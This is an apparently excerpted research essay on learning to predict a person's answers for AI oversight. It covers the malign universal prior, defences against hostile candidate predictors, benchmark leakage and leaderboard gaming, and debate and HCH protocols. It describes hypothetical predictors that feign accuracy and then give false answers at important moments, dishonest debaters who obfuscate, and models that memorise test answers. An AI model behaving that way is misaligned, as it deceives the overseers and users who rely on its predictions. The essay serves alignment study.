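A separate argument for expecting hostile candidates starts from the universal prior, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating from this prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes the core claim that many of these programs contain agents with preferences, who will try to influence the predictions and will be able to.

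In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor applies the claim to predicting a person. Someone sits in a sealed room and thinks for a year, and a predictor that uses such a prior has to predict what they will say. A short program can specify the physical laws of a universe where intelligent life may evolve. Its inhabitants could build many copies of our world and, in each copy, change what the person in the room says. The predictor's evidence fits the copies as well as the original.

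Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which the inhabitants run a trillion copies. A program for one copy must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the inhabitants' universe and the copy's location. A program for the original must specify the same laws, its own starting conditions and a location. If the two programs are about equally long, the copies together outweigh the original a trillion to one. They would still outweigh it if each copy took 39 more bits to describe, because a trillion is nearly 2⁴⁰.

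Wyeth had been a sceptic but changed his mind, partly because the universal prior does not account for the predictor being inside the world. He still lists many obstacles. The other universe must be simple and evolve intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence worlds they will never visit. The hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. He guesses that the prior "probably isn’t malign 'in practice'". The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that the universal prior is uncomputable, so reasoners inside a program cannot strictly use it or simulate anyone who does.

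Kosoy's query count depends on the total weight of malign hypotheses relative to the true one, and none of these arguments determines that ratio even roughly. The arguments also concern a prior that no one can run. But Taylor notes that a similar problem affects convolutional neural networks large enough to simulate a simple universe.

### Penalising computation

Simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation, so a prior that penalises computation might remove hypotheses that simulate one. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a Speed Prior, under which all data that take more than about n steps to compute share a total probability of 1/n. Data that took 10⁴⁰ steps to compute would have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁰.

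Taylor did not expect this to work, because a hypothesis could reason abstractly about how likely our world is to be a copy without simulating the other universe in full, and such reasoning can be both short and fast. A reader objected that the hypothesis would still have to simulate the copies' makers to know what they wanted to output. Christiano thought that networks without weight sharing were probably benign, because each computation step needs its own parameter, which severely penalises extra computation. But most large networks in use today share weights.

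A similar dispute followed Wyeth's essay. One commenter proposed a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total excess log loss over any competing program in the class is at most that program's length in bits. An opponent answered that a time limit would exclude our universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it is so inefficient. The search might then settle on a short program that is a good learner and has goals, and such a program could wait any length of time before giving a false prediction. The opponent offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the log loss bound rules this out.

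If the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows the predictor about 1,000 bits of excess loss in total. An answer to which the predictor gave a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss, so the bound allows about 50 such failures and does not limit when they happen. The bound is strong evidence of good average performance, but it does not guarantee good performance on any particular important question. A builder therefore has reason to choose among candidate predictors in a way that would still work if some were hostile.

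### Changing what the score counts

The simplest remedy is to score a random sample of the questions the system faces. In the invented example, where one question in ten is in S, the specialist's average excess loss is 0.46 nats and the generalist's is 0.02. The learner drops the specialist after about 21 answers. Random sampling works only while the mix of questions stays the same. If all of the first year's questions are in S, a random sample from that year contains only questions in S.

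A random sample also ensures good performance only on average, and the specialist can have the better average. With these losses, it does when S makes up more than 97% of the questions. At 98%, the specialist's average loss is 0.0049 nats per question lower than the generalist's, and the learner drops the generalist after about 1,900 answers. Its forecasts for the person on the remaining 2% are then off by 0.40.

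If those 2% are the largest purchases, the builder can multiply each loss by the question's importance. With a weight of ten on the 2%, the specialist falls behind by 0.083 weighted nats per question instead of moving ahead. The weights also magnify chance differences in loss, so the threshold has to rise from 9.2 to 92 to give a correct candidate the same protection from being eliminated by chance. Eliminating the specialist then takes about 1,100 answers.

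The builder has to know beforehand which questions matter. Taylor considered a related scheme for broad priors, giving more weight to hypotheses about places where predictions have the most influence. She was pessimistic because someone would have to get the weights right before they could predict anything, and a hostile hypothesis could exploit any mistake in them.

Another option is to eliminate candidates less readily. *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, by Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, assumes that one candidate has no true loss and that each candidate's observed losses may differ from its true ones by a total of up to C. The paper's learner keeps every candidate whose observed total is at most C and picks among them at random. For C = 50 and 100 candidates, its expected true loss is at most 565, and no learner can guarantee less than about 140. The usual method, which shrinks a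 candidate's weight exponentially as its observed loss grows, can do much worse, with a loss that grows almost as fast as C².

In the example, C would have to cover all the losses that the score leaves out. If 9,000 of 10,000 questions are outside S, the specialist's excess loss on those 9,000 is about 4,600 nats. A learner with that much tolerance would eliminate almost no predictors.

### Using each candidate where it predicts best

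The generalist is better outside S and the specialist is better inside it, so a learner can keep both. Learning theory treats this as a sleeping experts problem, in which each expert makes predictions on only some questions. The learner must do nearly as well as each expert on the questions that expert answers. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) uses the idea to protect overlapping groups of people. The same construction works for groups of questions, with one expert for each pair of a candidate predictor and a group.

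For log loss, the method goes as follows.

1. Give each of the N pairs a starting weight of 1/N.
2. When a question arrives, find the groups that contain it. Their pairs are awake.
3. Predict the weighted average of the awake pairs' forecasts.
4. After the person answers, multiply each awake pair's weight by the probability it gave to the answer, divided by the probability the average gave to it. Leave the sleeping pairs as they are.

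The proof uses the fact that step 4 doesn't change the total weight of the awake pairs, so the weights always add up to 1. No single weight can exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. The logarithm of a pair's weight starts at −ln N, and on each question where the pair is awake, it changes by the average's loss minus the pair's loss. Over all the questions in a group, the average's total loss is therefore at most ln N nats more than that of the best candidate for that group. This holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even if no candidate is correct.

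The example has 100 candidates and two groups, S and everything else. This makes 200 pairs, so the extra loss is at most 5.3 nats in each group. The table gives the results if 1,000 of the first 10,000 questions are in S and the person answers all of them.

| Predictor | Excess loss on S | Excess loss elsewhere | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Specialist | 0.0050 | 0.5100 | 0.4595 |
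| Combination, first 10,000 questions (at most) | 0.0103 | 0.0206 | 0.0196 |
| Combination, in the long run (at most) | 0.0050 | 0.0200 | 0.0185 |

The method still needs some answers from outside S. If the person has answered only questions in S, the pairs for the other group keep their starting weights, and the forecast for that group is a plain average of all 100 candidates. But the generalist is still in the pool, and finding it adds at most 5.3 nats of loss.

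With two groups, the added computation is small. While learning, the system runs all 100 candidates on each question, as the elimination learner does at first. After the weights settle, it stores two candidates instead of one, tests whether each question is in S, and runs the appropriate candidate. With a million overlapping groups, the system would maintain 100 million weights and might run a million membership tests per question. The extra loss would still be at most 18.4 nats per group, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of group-candidate pairs. Using many groups therefore requires few extra human answers but much more computation.

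A builder who discovers a neglected kind of question can add a group for it later. Blum and Lykouris point out that the learner can treat the new experts as having been asleep until then, without weakening its guarantees for the other groups.

### Many overlapping groups

Multi-group learning is the problem of finding one predictor that does nearly as well on every group in a collection as the best candidate for that group. A purchase can belong to several groups at once, such as purchases of property and purchases with borrowed money. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) notes that such overlaps rule out running a separate learner for each group. Splitting the questions into non-overlapping cells does not help much either, because 20 yes/no features make about a million cells, most of which would contain few answers.

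Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, analyse a predictor that a builder can fix after seeing n answered questions. They run a sleeping-experts method through the data once and average the weights it held along the way. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the predictor's excess loss on a group with a share p of the questions is roughly

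√(ln(KM) / (np))

for K candidates and M groups. Under an extra condition, the square root disappears. One version of the condition divides a group into regions whose questions all belong to the same groups, and requires the group's best candidate to beat every differing rival by a clear margin in each region. A margin over the group as a whole can be insufficient. The same predictor achieves the faster rate wherever the condition holds, and the builder need not know where that is.

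For 100 candidates, 1,000 groups and 100,000 answers, the formulas give these values, leaving out constants.

| Share of questions in the group | Answers from the group | General rate | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Multicalibration checks a predictor against the person's answers instead of against other predictors. In each group, the person should say yes to about 10% of the questions to which the predictor gives a 10% probability of yes, and likewise for every other probability. The specialist fails this check outside S, where it gives 10% and the person says yes half the time. Changing its forecast there to 50% removes all the excess loss, so in this example the repaired specialist does better than the generalist.

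It does so only because the person is equally likely to say yes to every question. Opposite errors can also cancel within a group here, as they did for property and shares bought with borrowed money. Multi-group learning would do better in such a case if some candidate distinguished the two kinds of question.

Multicalibration can also need more data. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, considers learners that cannot list all groups and candidates, so they must use a search procedure to find the best fit to the data. For multicalibration, such learners sometimes need 1/ε times as many answers as a learner with unlimited computation, or 20 times as many at ε = 0.05. For multi-group learning, Okoroafor shows that they need essentially no extra answers, provided the procedure searches over groups and candidates together.

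### Sets of questions that remain unprotected

A predictor with an average error of ε can be completely wrong on a fraction ε of the questions. With ε = 0.05, it may match the person exactly on 95% of questions and never predict their answer on the other 5%, which is 500 questions out of 10,000.

Group guarantees reduce this problem but don't remove it. In Okoroafor's version, as with the regularity theorem's tests, the limit within a group is ε divided by the group's share of the questions. To get a limit of 0.05 for every group with at least 1% of the questions, the builder needs about 4 million answers per unit of VC dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each question belongs to only a limited number of groups, and the builder can list them, about 40,000 answers per unit are enough.

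Finding the neglected group can be infeasible. Okoroafor constructs a case in which searching the groups or the candidates alone is easy, but searching for the best pair would solve the maximum cut problem. The goal in that problem is to divide a network's nodes into two sets with the most links between them, and computer scientists believe no fast method solves it in general. A learner might still avoid this search, but Okoroafor leaves open whether it can do so with the same number of answers.

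None of these remedies can protect a set of questions that no feasible test can recognise, because the sleeping-experts method requires knowing which experts are awake, and multicalibration requires averaging over the set. In general, testing can fail to detect a predictor that differs from a good one only on chosen inputs. The builder can still keep several candidate predictors and ask the person whenever the predictors disagree, which requires as many human answers as the earlier formulas imply.

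### Evidence from leaderboards and leaked tests

Recent studies of public AI rankings have found that choosing systems by their scores on known questions favours those fitted to the questions. None of these studies is about predicting one person's answers, but they examine the same kind of selection.

On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

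Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this result comes from a controlled experiment.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines models that were trained on the test questions. The study gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a few solved examples and a question, and let them continue writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. Across its outputs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its average score over 20 tests was 85.2, the highest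 of the four. With no credit for leaked questions, its average was 68.6, the lowest. The model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, so its average without leakage would probably fall between the two.

The same study ran two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on slightly modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the modified versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The modified tasks may also be somewhat harder, but one would expect a drop of this size from models that had specialised in the originals.

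*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) is more reassuring. Xiao and Cheng compared the scores of 47 public models on four well-known tests with their scores on reworded versions. The rankings on the original and reworded tests had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They also checked that their method could detect a real specialist. A model deliberately trained on the questions in a school mathematics test fell 17 places when the wording changed.

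The two studies are compatible. If all candidates have seen a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when one candidate has seen much more of the test than its rivals, which is also the problem in Taylor's scenario. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, the ranking changes meaningfully when the uneven advantage reaches about 16 percentage points. They studied models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, and ERNIE's reliance on leaked questions suggests that newer models can differ more.

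*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) avoids known questions by scoring models on newly published text. It measures how well each model compresses the text, which amounts to measuring log loss. A builder choosing among predictors of one person can similarly score them on answers the person gave after the predictors' training data ends. The predictors cannot have memorised these answers, but one may still specialise in the kinds of question the person has recently faced, so the builder also needs separate scores for rare or new kinds.

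## Using the predictor many times in one computation

An error that is tolerable in one predicted answer can become serious when a computation uses thousands of predicted answers. Taylor became interested in prediction because of a proposal that needs that many.

### Why HCH needs so many answers

HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is Christiano's attempt to define what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone has. In HCH, a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If someone asks Hugh whether to buy a company, he might ask one copy about the company's debts and another about its lawsuits, and the second copy might ask further copies about each lawsuit.

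The number of answers grows quickly with the depth of the consultation. If everyone asks ten questions and the consultation goes three levels deep, one decision takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 answers. Six levels take 1,111,111 answers, more than nine years of full-time work for a real person answering one a minute. Any practical version therefore has to use predicted answers.

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he saw many problems with it. He later wrote that it was probably not aligned. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned a similar idea into a training method that builds up feedback on difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

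A builder could try to predict the final answer of the whole arrangement, or replace the person with Ĥ at every step and run the result. Christiano stressed that these are very different. He expected the step-by-step version to predict HCH less accurately but to be easier to build.

### Two answers that always add up to one

Taylor used two questions, "a" and "b", to show how much the two approaches can differ. The person answers 0 to one question and 1 to the other, but the data don't show which is which. The best prediction for each question is therefore 50% for 0 and 50% for 1, and we can assume Ĥ outputs exactly that. The computation then adds the two answers.

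| Sum | Person | Two separate calls to Ĥ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Although ε is zero for each question, the total variation distance between the two columns is 0.5 because separate calls lose the correlation between the answers. With ten such pairs, the chance that all ten sums are correct is 1 in 1,024.

The good candidate includes this information. It puts half its probability on "a is 0 and b is 1" and half on the reverse, so it gives a sum of 1 with certainty. But suppose a rival candidate treats the two answers as independent coin flips. Both candidates give 50% for "a", so a KWIK learner has no reason to query the person. Without the answer to "a", they also both give 50% for "b", so the learner never makes a query and never rules out the rival.

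The builder could expose this rival by asking the person both questions and comparing the answers. In a long computation, though, a correlation may show up only in a very long experiment. Suppose the good candidate correctly predicts that an even number of a certain thousand yes/no answers will be yes, while the rival again treats the answers as independent coin flips. Both make the same predictions for any 999 of the answers. Asking all thousand questions would test the rival, but it gives an even number a 50% chance, so each test puts it only 0.69 nats further behind the good candidate. A learner with 100 candidates drops one that is 9.2 nats behind, which would take 14 such sets of questions, or 14,000 human answers. A hostile candidate could also contain a false pattern hidden in any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets of the questions.

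Taylor wrote that she had basically given up on using untrusted candidates to predict large computations made of calls to H, because a candidate could change the correlations in too many ways that short experiments would not detect.

### Clones with fresh traits

She suggested treating the computation over Ĥ as useful in itself, whether or not it predicts the same computation over H. Each call to Ĥ is then like consulting a clone of the person, with unknown traits sampled anew from the AI system's probability distribution over them.

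One of Bob's clones may name green as his favourite colour, the next blue and the next red, even though Bob always gives the same answer. If four colours are equally likely, two clones agree a quarter of the time, and ten clones all agree only once in 262,144 tries.

Taylor did not expect this to be a serious problem for most uses of HCH. People with different favourite colours can work together on a tax return, and the clones will differ only slightly if the system knows a lot about the person. Christiano told her that he was also optimistic that such a computation would be useful, but pessimistic about predicting HCH with its correlations intact.

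The differences do matter when two answers have to fit together. Suppose a company's owner would either sell the old office and buy a new one, or do neither, and the predictor gives each plan 50%. If one clone decides about the sale and another about the purchase, half the time the company ends up with two offices or none. The builder can avoid this by including the first clone's decision in the second clone's question, but has to notice beforehand that the two answers depend on each other.

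Drawing a fresh clone for each question also changes how risk is spread. Suppose the data leave a 1% chance that the person is someone who would always obey a certain kind of fraudulent email. If a computation asks the real person about 1,000 such emails, there is a 99% chance that they obey none and a 1% chance that they obey all of them. If it asks 1,000 clones instead, about ten will obey, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. Clones are therefore better if the computation can tolerate about ten bad answers, but much worse if a single bad answer would ruin it.

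### How the error adds up

Even with clones as the standard, Ĥ is only within ε of the best prediction. If two distributions are ε apart, we can draw an answer from each so that the two answers differ with probability ε. If we draw answers this way at every call and they never differ, the two computations are identical. By the union bound, the probability that they differ at least once in N calls is at most N × ε, so the results are at most N × ε apart.

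For 1,000 calls and a total error of 0.1, ε has to be 0.0001. By the 1/ε² rule, KWIK learning then needs a million times as many human answers as it does for ε = 0.1. With ten candidates, the number of answers rises from 12,400 to 12.4 billion, which would take about 100,000 years of full-time work at one answer a minute.

The union bound is close to exact when each error is an outright wrong answer, but it can be far too high when the errors are small shifts in probability. Suppose the best prediction is 50% on every question and Ĥ predicts 51%. For 1,000 calls, the union bound is 10, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. Excess log losses add up over independent calls, however, and applying Pinsker's inequality to their total gives a distance of at most 0.32.

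A builder can also train on whole computations. Suppose real people carry out n of them in full, and the learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on the records. A general bound that Foster and colleagues use implies that the distance over an entire computation is then at most

√(2 ln(K/δ) / n)

however many steps it has. For ten candidates, a 1% chance of failure and a distance of 0.1, that takes about 1,400 recorded computations. At 1,000 answers each, this is 1.4 million human answers instead of 12.4 billion. The bound is an average over computations like the recorded ones, however, and people must first do 1,400 times the very work that the predictor was supposed to save them.

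For rare harmful answers, the limit must be on relative error, which multiplies across calls. If each call can make a catastrophe at most 1 + ε times as likely, N calls can make it up to (1 + ε)^N times as likely. For 1,000 calls, that factor is about 21,000 at ε = 0.01 and 2.7 at ε = 0.001. Christiano said in his exchange with Cohen that HCH might therefore require an ε as small as 1/N. He also expected the number of queries to the person to grow at least as fast as 1/ε. If both hold, training a predictor for computations with N calls takes at least on the order of N human answers, about as many as doing one such computation by hand, so the predictor saves work only over many computations. Christiano wondered whether the predictors could avoid this by also learning from what the person would have said elsewhere in the tree of questions, but said he had not thought about it in years.

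### What voting repairs

To keep local errors from spreading, Taylor suggested sampling Ĥ several times on the same question and taking a majority vote. If each sample is right 90% of the time and the samples err independently, a majority of five is wrong only when at least three are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. A majority of 13 is wrong just under 0.01% of the time, which is low enough to keep the total error across 1,000 calls to 0.1. Where voting works, reaching this accuracy takes 13 times the computation instead of a million times as many human answers.

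Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a single mistake. A separate call to a language model handles each move, and the system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chosen answer is right with probability

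1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.9 and k = 5, voting gives the wrong answer about once in 59,000 votes, and each vote takes just over six samples on average. Relatively small models were enough.

Majority voting works only on steps where no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If Ĥ gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 85% of the time. A predictor with 90% accuracy might be wrong at random on one sample in ten, or it might always be wrong on the same tenth of the questions. Voting nearly eliminates the random errors but doesn't remove the repeated ones, which number about 100 in a computation with 1,000 calls. Asking Ĥ the same question several times helps distinguish the two cases, because random errors make the answers vary.

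Using several different models can help only if they fail on different questions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), which analyses how best to weigh expert opinions, calls the assumption that experts err independently the only truly restrictive one in the standard theory. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. MAKER discards badly formatted answers for a related reason, since a formatting error can be a sign that the reasoning has also gone wrong.

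Voting also requires a single answer to agree on. Christiano gave the example of a system that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Its copies hardly ever propose the same answer, so they have to discuss the options and settle on one. If they can't tell good answers from bad, the error rate stays at 1%. He also saw a problem with sequences of decisions, because each step may depend on a plan that only one copy had in mind. And when the person's own answers vary, voting makes the predictions match the person less closely. If someone says yes 70% of the time, the majority answer from five perfect samples will be yes 84% of the time.

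### Debate with a judge whose answers vary

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a hard question, and a human judges the outcome. The theory models the question as a long computation that consults human judgement at many steps, much like HCH. Debate is meant to reach the right result with few real human answers. The debaters predict what a person would say, and the judge asks actual people.

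*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows the human answers to vary, and errors accumulate in the same way. In a computation of T steps, changes of about 1/T in the probabilities of the human answers can add up to a large change in the result. The paper therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz (this K is not the number of candidates). This means that if two sources of answers differ by at most ε in the probability of a yes to any question, the probability that the computation outputs yes differs by at most K × ε.

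Every computation of T steps meets this condition with a K proportional to T, again by the union bound. Some computations meet it with a much smaller K. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes, and outputs the majority answer. To overturn the result, an error has to lower nearly all of these probabilities by about 0.2, and K is about 4.2. If the computation instead outputs yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, and each is certain to be yes, K is 1,000.

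The condition directly limits the damage from predicted answers. For a total error of 0.1, the majority computation needs an ε of about 0.024. By the 1/ε² rule, that takes about 18 times as many human answers as ε = 0.1, compared with a million times as many under the union bound.

The debate itself goes as follows.

1. At each step, debater A states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. A and B each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the answer at this step is yes or no, with the probability A stated.
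3. B may stop the debate at any step and dispute A's probability.
4. If B does, the judge puts that one question to people many times. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability.
5. If B never objects, A's final answer stands.

In the paper's example, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. A says three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. B objects, and raters then look at only that study.

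The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human answers grows with K² and doesn't depend on T, so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. The constants are very large. For the majority example, the published protocol requires hundreds of millions of judgements on the disputed question.

The theorem also assumes that the honest debaters know the probabilities of the human's answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. The human answers in their model are independent draws, as with Taylor's clones, so the result does not restore the correlations lost by calling Ĥ separately.

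### Arguments that survive errors in their parts

The 2023 protocol requires a debater to write out the whole argument. A recursive debate avoids this by splitting a claim into subclaims and examining one of them further, but a dishonest debater can exploit the splitting. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a very large number is prime, but it is actually the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that she is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. One of these claims is false, but Bob can't identify it without factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

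*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. With q ranges, he can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The proof uses a form of outcome indistinguishability, the same standard that a bounded predictor can meet.

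An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε: when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. The errors may be correlated in any way. (An earlier version defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

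Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. To overturn it, 17 of those 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. Without stability, Alice still can't gain by being dishonest, but the protocol may reject a true argument.

Stability tolerates any correlation among errors as long as the errors are small. It does not solve Taylor's problem with "a" and "b", where each predicted answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, because an error rate that high makes the limit uninformative.

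Bob's computation in this protocol grows as 2 to the power 3q for q subclaims, which is about 130 million for nine subclaims and over 10⁸⁹ for 99. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob checks that her argument is stable, and she loses if it isn't. He then picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

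If Alice's claim about the 66 studies is false, at least 17 of them are not as she says, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels with 99 subclaims each and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, and 293 runs catch the false claim 99% of the time. Checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions and has no information about how they reach their answers. In this example, any such protocol needs at least about 60 judgements.

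*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), removes the second debater. It covers computations whose result holds even if a small fraction of the human answers are corrupted, a related but stricter kind of stability. The computation must also be fixed in advance.

Both of the stability-based debate protocols assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge instead errs at random 5% of the time, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of the 293 runs above, which would ruin the whole set. Having nine independent judges decide each final question by majority vote reduces the chance of any wrong verdict in 293 runs to just below 1%, but requires about 2,600 judgements.

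Stability also does not ensure that the rule for combining the subclaims is sound. If 40 of the 66 studies reuse one flawed data set, a simple majority vote counts that data set 40 times. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

### When the judge is wrong every time

Taking more samples cannot correct the answer to a question that people reliably get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers a debate in which people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. His protocol lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds despite errors on any such set.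 The same rule could also handle errors that a predictor makes every time.

It is hard to decide which questions an error rate should cover. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could ask strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. The builder can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. HCH has the same weakness, because the questions that copies ask one another may be nothing like the ones the builder used to test Ĥ.

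The commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lower it a little, an option he called not amazing.

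## Measuring how well current AI models predict people

Researchers would ideally check a prediction of H(x), a person's true distribution over answers to a question, by asking the person the same question several hundred times, but people remember what they said. Each person therefore gives only one fresh answer per question, and a single yes is consistent with both a 51% and a 100% chance of yes. So researchers can't measure how far a prediction is from a person's true distribution on one question. They can measure only averages over many questions or many people, and even an average may not determine that distance.

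### Why a second answer matters

Suppose Ann has a 70% chance of saying yes to each question, while Ben always says yes to 70% of the questions and always says no to the rest, and nothing in the questions reveals which are which. A predictor gives yes a probability of 70% every time, for both of them. With one answer per question, the two records look alike, and the predictor's average log loss is 0.61 nats on each. But its total variation distance from Ann is 0, while its distance from Ben averages 0.42, with 0.3 on the questions he says yes to and 0.7 on the rest.

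Log loss on held-out answers (answers the predictor has not seen) therefore shows which of two predictors is better, but not how far either is from the person. We can use Pinsker's inequality to bound that distance only if we know the excess log loss, which is the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss anyone could reach. That lowest loss is 0.61 nats for Ann and zero for Ben.

Asking every question a second time separates the two, because Ann repeats her earlier answer 58% of the time and Ben always does. The wait between sessions has to be long enough for people to forget their answers, but short enough that few of them change their minds.

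### What match rates imply about distance

Some studies take the share of questions on which the predicted answer matches the real one and divide it by the person's own retest consistency. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of perfection. For Ann, always guessing yes scores 0.70/0.58 = 1.21, although the guesser's distance from her is 0.30, while a perfect copy of her scores exactly 1. With more than two answers, the ratio can be even higher. If someone gives a favourite answer 40% of the time and each of six others 10%, always guessing the favourite is right 40% of the time, but the person matches their own earlier answer only 22% of the time, so the ratio is 1.8.

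The match rate and the retest rate are more informative when reported separately, because together they bound the average total variation distance between the predictor's answer distribution and the person's, H(x). When a predicted answer and a real one are drawn independently, they differ with probability at least equal to this distance. The average distance is therefore at most the mismatch rate, and it equals that rate if the predictor always gives the same answer to the same question. The average distance is also at least the retest rate minus the match rate, because replacing the person's second answer with the predictor's changes the chance of a match by at most the distance.

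The mismatch rate is also an upper limit on ε, the predictor's average distance from the best prediction, because the real answer, given the data, is a draw from that best prediction. The lower limit applies only to the predictor's distance from the person, which includes the error due to missing evidence.

### How well models predict individuals

The newest figures come from the 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. After removing 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, the researchers gave the model some information about each person and asked it to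 predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Match rate | Divided by retest rate | Average distance from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.10 to 0.31 |
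| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0 |

The ranges in the last column come from the two limits above. Their lower ends are too high if people partly remembered their first answers. The upper limit implies that the best prompted prediction has an average ε of at most 0.27.

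The ratio makes weak predictors look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. The 2024 version of the study reported 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was a ratio of this kind, not a raw match rate. On a scale where giving everyone the most common answer scores 0% and matching the retest rate scores 100%, predictions from demographics score 5%, and predictions from the interview and survey answers together score 67%.

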